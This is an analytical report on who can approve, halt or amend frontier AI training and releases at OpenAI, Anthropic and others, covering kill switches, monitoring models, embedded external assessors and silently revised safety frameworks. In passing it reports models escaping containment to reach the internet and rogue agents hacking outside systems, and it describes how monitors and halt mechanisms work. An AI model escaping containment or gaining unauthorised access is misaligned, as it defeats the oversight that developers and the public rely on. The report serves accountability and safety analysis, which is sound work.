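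After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused research jobs one at a time and resumed those it considered safe. Each job needed somebody's agreement to restart, so that person or team held an approval right for a few weeks, though no published OpenAI rule created one. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after setting higher standards for the training environment, and somebody had to decide that the run met them. OpenAI announced the restart four days later, so nobody outside the company could have objected before it began.

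The September pause followed another failure, in which an internal research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. A person with the right to stop a model can do so only if the switch works.

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documents for training runs on 28 September, while training was still paused, and resumed training three days later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company had moved this work into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

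It isn't clear who decided on 1 October that these defences were good enough, or whether the SSC had to agree. If OpenAI had written the safety documentation it recommended, someone could have approved or rejected it before the restart. Requiring a document is a much weaker safeguard if the team that wants to resume training can also approve it.

### Who can give a halt order

OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its research jobs, called the Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) reports that the system cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene".

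凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each job must repeatedly request permission to run the model. When someone or something orders a halt, the Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the system refuses its next request. The 35-second delay comes from permissions that the system stores temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. The system already covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models.

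In some cases, OpenAI lets software stop a model without an order from a person, because a person might take too long. Monitoring models check a research model's reasoning and actions, and depending on the risk they can either alert staff or pause the job directly. 日本時事新聞 reports that a training job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

People can also be responsible for halting a run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after an urgent alert to rule out a real problem, and must pause the run at once if they can't.

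The new procedure would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, if the system had given that day's alert its highest priority. The staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to an evaluation and then let the evaluation continue. Under the new procedure, confirming that the activity was real would have been a reason to stop, and they could have let the evaluation continue only by showing that the alert was a false alarm.

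In its description of this procedure, OpenAI does not specify whether all three teams must agree that an alert is false. If the research team can dismiss an alert alone, the decision rests with people who want their experiment to finish. Requiring the safety or security team to agree would give one of them a veto over continuing, and would rarely take more than a few minutes.

The phrase "a decision to intervene" also doesn't specify who else can order a halt. A junior researcher who notices something alarming overnight might be able to stop the job directly, or might have to find a manager first. Since a mistaken halt usually wastes only some computing time, OpenAI could let many people order one and far fewer people lift it. The opposite arrangement would deter staff from using the switch, however fast it was.

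### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These were stronger protections against the theft of a model and against its misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) made the final decision and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead.

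On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards. The company said it had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule this out. The decision made the release safer without stopping it, so it is weak evidence of whether the two officers would have given up a launch. Jared Kaplan was the RSO at the time, so both officers were co-founders. Anthropic's announcement is good evidence of what the company decided, but outsiders don't know whether the two men disagreed or any staff objected.

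In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI announced pauses days later. By 2 September, Anthropic had paused some AI training after its models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

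Anthropic's policy required Amodei and the RSO to approve its Risk Reports, so the two were probably responsible for the original judgement that training could continue. It is much less clear from the policy who ordered the pause. The policy gives the RSO the job of approving "relevant" development decisions, but a company doesn't need approval to stop. Somebody has to initiate the pause, and an officer who has just approved a report in favour of continuing may be slow to do so.

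Google DeepMind's rules name more possible decision-makers. Its 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. The policy lists three councils as examples and joins them with "and/or", so one council's approval might be enough. Approving a response plan also isn't necessarily the same as approving the model's release. A dated record of one case, showing which council met and what it approved, would be more useful than another list of councils for establishing who had the final say.

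## Outside testers, customers and the public

In most of those recorded decisions, the people who could say yes or no worked for the developer or sat on one of its boards. Outside the company, testers can publish their findings, customers can refuse to buy, and voters can press for new laws. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to hold back a model until any of these groups agrees.

### What Anthropic's reviewers can do

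In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, a review is mandatory only for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model. A review requested by the trust may be public or private, and Anthropic doesn't specify who decides. A private review could help the trustees, but the public might never learn that the reviewer had disagreed with the company.

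The trustees' veto over reviewers is useful. Anthropic's rules exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates who work there. The rules also call for reviewers with reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on contracts with AI companies shouldn't qualify. Deciding who meets that standard takes judgement, and the trustees have less reason than management to favour a lenient reviewer. However, they can only reject Anthropic's choices, not appoint a reviewer themselves.

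Reviewers receive almost the whole report, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly on the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements, and say whether the public version leaves out anything relevant to those disagreements. They may also criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic wants their judgments to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees.

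However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can release a model even if a reviewer concludes that it is too dangerous, and the policy doesn't oblige them to reply. They may have decided before the review begins. If they approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board that day, Anthropic can wait until 8 March to send it to the reviewer, whose comments would then be due on 7 April. The 30-day deadline is only a request, so a late review doesn't delay anything. Anthropic also usually gathers informal comments from outsiders on the draft, and these may influence the officers more because they arrive before the decision.

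Before the current review rules existed, outside comments on Claude Opus 4.6 arrived after the model's release. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, and published its review on 12 March, about five weeks after customers began using the model. A late review can still improve the next report, and METR has had good access to evidence. While preparing its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

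In October 2026 Anthropic let a team from METR, an outside evaluator, work inside the company with "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people had company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

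METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could "accelerate other AI developers". That's a respectable reason, since a faster race would also be a safety problem. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one. Anthropic effectively has an approval right over the publication of evidence, but not over METR's conclusions.

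METR also assessed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to happen periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This schedule suits dangers inside a company, which can begin long before a release, but it also means that no particular decision has to wait for METR's assessment.

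### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has long invited outsiders to test its models, but some of its contracts require testers to get its written approval before they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts, which also treat outputs from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. A tester who found a serious danger in an unreleased model could tell OpenAI at once, but would need its permission to warn the public before the release, even though a public warning would be the tester's best means of stopping the release.

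OpenAI handled advice better when it prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. If it had to publish such reasons for every major release, outsiders would at least know when it had rejected its testers' advice.

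Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model comes too late. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version couldn't have caught it. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would begin the work.

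| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase focuses on that one run |
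| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff can, from early December, use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must first approve each staff member. Staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make unreasonable refusals more embarrassing for OpenAI.

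If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This may be the most important term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release, which Transluce can't do, and a serious finding could reach the directors without management editing it first. But Transluce's published terms set no deadline for the committee to respond, and they don't require a release or training run to wait for the findings.

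#### Who controls publication

Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI sees the report early and can request redactions of non-public information. Terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* add a restriction for Apollo, which can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

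*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication of a security flaw protects the public, because attackers could use the details. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that staff skipped a required test, especially if OpenAI plans to release the model in the meantime.

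#### The dispute over access

Several researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

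The critics are right about access. Transluce itself states that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, even though it agreed to the terms and has good reason to stay friendly with its host. The missing Slack messages could matter a great deal, because an outsider who could read conversations across teams might have connected what one OpenAI team noticed in May with the problems other staff were handling in July.

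It is harder to judge whether OpenAI is backing away from the promise or just starting slowly. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said publicly that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" an overpromise. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the subject well, but he also had a grievance. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI still denies assessors access to Slack then, Korbak's explanation will be much more plausible. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as voluntary but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

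More access wouldn't by itself give assessors any power over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate a concern. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, so it could easily release a model between assessments.

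A company could give assessors' findings more weight, without giving assessors a veto, by promising not to release a model until its safety committee had read the latest assessment and answered any serious objection in writing. The committee would still decide, and a reasonable deadline for the assessor would prevent endless delay. This would be a small change for OpenAI, which already sends Transluce's full findings to its committee.

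### Voluntary testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute also test companies' models. Both used to be called AI Safety Institutes. In 2024 Altman said OpenAI was working with the US institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next model, NDTV reported. That August the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US institute's parent agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let the institute receive major new models before and after release, study their risks and suggest improvements.

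Early access lets outside testers find problems while the company can still fix them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Government testers may also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company's staff don't. If a company ignored their warning and a disaster followed, it would find that decision awkward to explain.

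But these agreements don't let either institute delay a release. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes its model review as "informed by" outside tests, including the institutes'. This consultation is voluntary. If the UK institute found that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, it could tell the company and alert ministers, but it would need somebody else's legal power to stop a launch.

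Because companies share their models voluntarily, they could give an institute less access to the next model if it demanded more time or published harsh conclusions. The institutes might therefore soften their demands to keep their access. A law requiring companies to share models would remove that pressure, even if it gave the institutes no veto.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Customers usually exert power over an AI company by refusing to buy. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

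The government wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its case rests on accountability. Congress, the courts and elected leaders set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace some of those officials, but Anthropic is unelected. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander would have good reason to worry about a tool whose maker could change its behaviour during an operation.

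In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hadn't caught up with this. In his view, Anthropic could refuse to supply a product for those two uses without claiming the right to make military decisions.

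Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. It knows more than most customers about when its model fails, and a supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some use should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for that use. Legislators have a better claim than a company to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, because that isn't a technical question. But the government could have accepted Anthropic's right to refuse and bought from another company. The government's right to decide what soldiers do with a model doesn't obviously include a right to punish a company for not selling on its terms.

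Two courts have ruled on the punishment under different laws and reached different results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood as of mid-November.

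A supplier can still ask for limits in a contract. If the customer agrees to seek permission for certain uses, the supplier holds an approval right over those uses. But the September ruling makes it riskier to insist on such limits with a government, which can respond with a penalty that affects much more than the contract. In either case, the people whom the government might watch or target have no approval right and depend on the law, or on a supplier that happens to share their concerns.

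### What public consent would require

Most of the people a catastrophic model could hurt have no contract with its developer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

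Requiring public buy-in would be close to an approval right for the public, because development would have to wait if people didn't agree. But the statement is only a few lines long and doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a large majority in an opinion poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum. It also isn't clear whether one country could agree on behalf of the rest. If Americans approved and Europeans refused, an American company could claim public support for a project that put both at risk.

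Current polls suggest that few Americans want AI to develop faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought development was too fast, while 8% thought it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

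The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about consent in its 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults. Of those polled, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so this result deserves more caution than those of the independent polls, though they point in a similar direction.

None of these polls asked people to approve or reject a particular model. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still want a new model that was better at diagnosing cancer, while someone else might want companies to withdraw the models they already sell. The answers also don't show how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. Attitudes also differ between countries. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin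 America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

The popularity of chatbots doesn't prove that the public consents to the training of new models. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the training of its successor, and people who refuse to use chatbots would also be harmed if that successor caused a catastrophe.

No company's safety framework includes a procedure for getting the public's consent. There are practical reasons for this. A company can't publish instructions for making a pathogen so that voters can judge its safeguards, and a public vote on every model would be too slow. OpenAI's collective alignment projects have asked members of the public how its models should behave, but they don't give anyone a vote on whether the company should build or release a model.

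Companies also have a competitive reason not to promise to accept a public refusal. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The same argument applies whether the public or the company's own safety staff asks for the pause. The argument is serious, but a company can use it to reject almost any limit that its competitors haven't accepted.

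These objections are much weaker against asking the public about general limits. A few hundred randomly chosen citizens could hear from experts over several weekends, without seeing anything secret, and then recommend how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and for what benefits. A company could promise to explain publicly any decision that exceeded the citizens' limit. That would still be consultation, since the company could go ahead after explaining itself. A legislature would have to write the limit into law to make it a veto that applied to every developer.

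## Who can change the rules

A company can change the limits in its own safety framework, while changing a limit set by law requires the legislature to act. An approval right in a framework is therefore only as secure as the procedure for amending the framework.

Suppose the chief executive of Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, can't release a model until the board's safety committee approves it. If she can also amend the policy, she can delete that requirement and then release the model without breaking a rule. If amendments need the full board's approval, the committee keeps its veto for as long as most directors want it to. The veto is secure only if the committee must agree to any change in its own powers.

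Delaying when amendments take effect would also help. If Halden's amendments took effect sixty days after publication, the chief executive could still abolish the veto, but not in time for this week's release.

### How companies amend their frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because both officers make the proposal, an RSO who opposed a change could presumably refuse to propose it. The board can reject a proposal, but the policy doesn't provide for the board to make one.

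The trust's approval rights are less secure than they look. For example, the company needs the LTBT's agreement to its choice of outside reviewers, but the board would only have to consult the trustees to remove that requirement. The trustees' main protection is their power to elect most of the directors.

Outsiders now get less warning of a change. In May 2025, Anthropic promised to update the public version of its policy before any change took effect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has allowed itself to publish a change on the day it takes effect, so the company could rely on a weaker rule the same day the board approves it.

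At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations on proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides, just as with releases. The chief executive can therefore relax the standard they apply to releases, unless the board intervenes. Leadership can't use this procedure to remove the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, because that power is also in an agreement that OpenAI can't end without California's consent.

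The SAG, several senior officers and executive leadership can propose updates to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI calls this an "update and approval process" but doesn't name anyone who approves updates. It presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, but doesn't specify whether they see an update before it takes effect. The legal department is a natural choice to run a document that exists to satisfy the law, but an update that weakens a rule can be unwise even if it is legal.

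*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function", which lets the company move decisions to a different body without amending the framework. Meta changed its framework in March 2025 but kept the version number, 1.1, so copies downloaded before and after the change contain different rules under the same name. After one of the edits, the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

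Google DeepMind and Meta both publish accounts of their numbered revisions. Google DeepMind explained its first two revisions in announcements and listed the changes for its third inside the document. Meta attached a change log to version 2.

### What Anthropic rewrote in February 2026

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and the company couldn't put them in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic had to replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready.

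Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed these requirements. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop well-resourced state hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry. The duty to delay now applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

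The rewrite also removed a requirement that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the duty to write the case in version 3.0. The change may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each clearly more capable model.

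The policy's approval clauses changed less than its safety requirements did:

| Decision | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead in an ordinary case | Chief executive and RSO approve | Same | Same |
| Telling the board and LTBT | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after approval | Same as 3.0 |
| Relying on competitors' similar risks | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, apparently by amending the policy | Board and LTBT must approve if the argument plays a major role | Same as 3.0 |
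| Using interim safeguards | Chief executive and RSO approve | No such clause | No such clause |
| Choosing outside reviewers for risk reports | No such clause | Company consults the board and LTBT | Company consults the board; LTBT must approve |
| Requesting an outside review | No such clause | No body has this right | LTBT may request one |
| Settling unclear wording | RSO or chief executive decides | RSO decides | Same as 3.0 |
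| Changing the policy | Board approves after consulting the LTBT | Same | Same |

The trust gained the most, going from no vetoes over these decisions under version 2.2 to two by July. The board also gained an explicit vote when marginal risk matters, but this may change little. Anthropic's old exception for competitors was in a footnote to the amendment clause, which suggests that the board would already have had to approve lower safeguards.

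Both bodies lost the right to hear about a decision before the company acted on it. This is a bigger loss for the board, because the directors have general authority to tell the chief executive to stop, and advance notice gave them a chance to use it. Version 3.0 also drops Anthropic's promise to tell a relevant US government agency if a model needed more than the baseline safeguards.

The chief executive and the RSO still sign off, but they now have more discretion. They used to decide whether a model had met a standard, and the policy set out what followed if it hadn't. Now they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could, with relatively little downside, require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, but version 3.4 contains no such rule.

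### The argument over the pause

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company would lose by doing alone what would be best if they all did it. It argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

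GovAI describes a second justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

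Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. According to GovAI, the original 2023 exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy.

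In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic argued that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. The same critic recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding. Another believed that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies who is quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he had never believed in the policy and called it empty.

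A promise can be worth something even if its author can change it, and the critics go too far if they deny this. Anthropic had to get its board's approval, publish the new text and accept a good deal of criticism. Those obstacles would deter some changes, though they didn't deter this one.

A narrower and stronger criticism is that Anthropic could have kept the pause and used its exception if a competitor made that necessary, since it conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". GovAI considered this option and objected that it would give Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But Anthropic has the same reason under version 3.0, which also lets it go ahead on that argument. The improvement is that the board and the trust must now both agree.

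GovAI researchers disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but became more positive. They thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They were less alarmed than others partly because they had already doubted Anthropic would pause. The harshest critics also thought the old promise to pause had done little to constrain the company, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether replacing it was a betrayal or an overdue correction.

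In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it did pause some training later that year. Having dropped the commitment, the company now decides case by case whether to pause.

### How often companies leave changes out of their summaries

Most people who want to know what a company has changed in its safety framework will read the company's own summary. In a 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those summaries leave out. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers, including files that companies had replaced without a new version number, then traced twelve revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver. Anthropic's two revisions were from version 1.0 to 2.0 and from 2.2 to 3.0.

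For each revision, Zhu matched every commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu grouped new commitments separately. The comparison produced 710 entries. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

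Zhu then coded the change as announced if someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Zhu coded it as partially announced if the account mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and as silent if the account didn't mention the subject at all.

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which left eight revisions with 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and were silent about 118. The share of silent changes was therefore 30% (118 ÷ 392), or 64% if partially announced changes count as silent too (252 ÷ 392).

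Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its safety policy in more than 14,000 words, but fully announced only 28 of 86 material changes and didn't mention 27. It announced the end of its pause commitment, but not that it had stopped promising to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five smaller revisions but not for this one.

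In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to reduce the interim risk promptly, partly through measures that the chief executive and the RSO could approve. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account either. It partly replaced a mandatory rule with an approval right for two officers, more than a year before the public argument about the pause.

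#### Changes to governance clauses

Companies were least likely to fully announce changes to governance. Of the 67 governance changes in revisions that came with an account of what changed, 78% were unannounced or only partially announced, the highest share of any of Zhu's nine categories. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its change log, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but did not say that the reviews could become less frequent.

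Only 36% of the governance changes were completely silent, a lower share than for changes to testing methods or the involvement of outsiders. Zhu didn't test whether the differences between categories could be due to chance, and the governance category covers much more than approval rights. Even so, the change log isn't a reliable way to find out whether a committee has lost its veto.

Zhu also found that 75% of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments and counts a change as weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment, so it doesn't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. They said nothing at all about 33% and 30% respectively, so the difference comes mainly from companies mentioning the subject of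 a change without saying they had loosened a rule.

#### How reliable the coding was

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. The same model then repeated the coding in three fresh runs, and Zhu re-examined all 249 entries where any run differed from the existing codes.

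Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Both models scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and on its direction, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements about announcement were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

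The 64% figure fell only slightly during the re-examination, from 67%, but the 30% figure fell from 53%, so it deserves more caution. No person other than Zhu coded the changes. Zhu also used only Anthropic's models, although the sample included Anthropic's policies. A check by people or by another company's model would make the results more convincing.

Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction, which goes further than existing legal duties to publish and justify changes.

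### Changing the meaning without changing the text

A new interpretation can change what a policy requires without changing its wording. Unlike an amendment, it leaves no new text to compare with the old one.

At Anthropic, the RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The RSO can make these calls without board approval, without consulting the trust and without publishing the result. For example, the RSO approves "relevant" development decisions. If the RSO took "relevant" to include every large training run in March but only the riskiest ones in June, far fewer runs would need approval, and a redline wouldn't show the change because the policy's wording would be the same.

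Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Version 3.0 left out that aim and the chief executive's role in settling ambiguities.

Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had used different tasks without amending the policy. It believed the new tests were better but acknowledged that one reading of the policy would have required an amendment, and it resolved the ambiguity in version 2.0. In the same review, it reported finishing some tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Both decisions look sensible, but each time the company judged its own compliance and then rewrote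 the rule.

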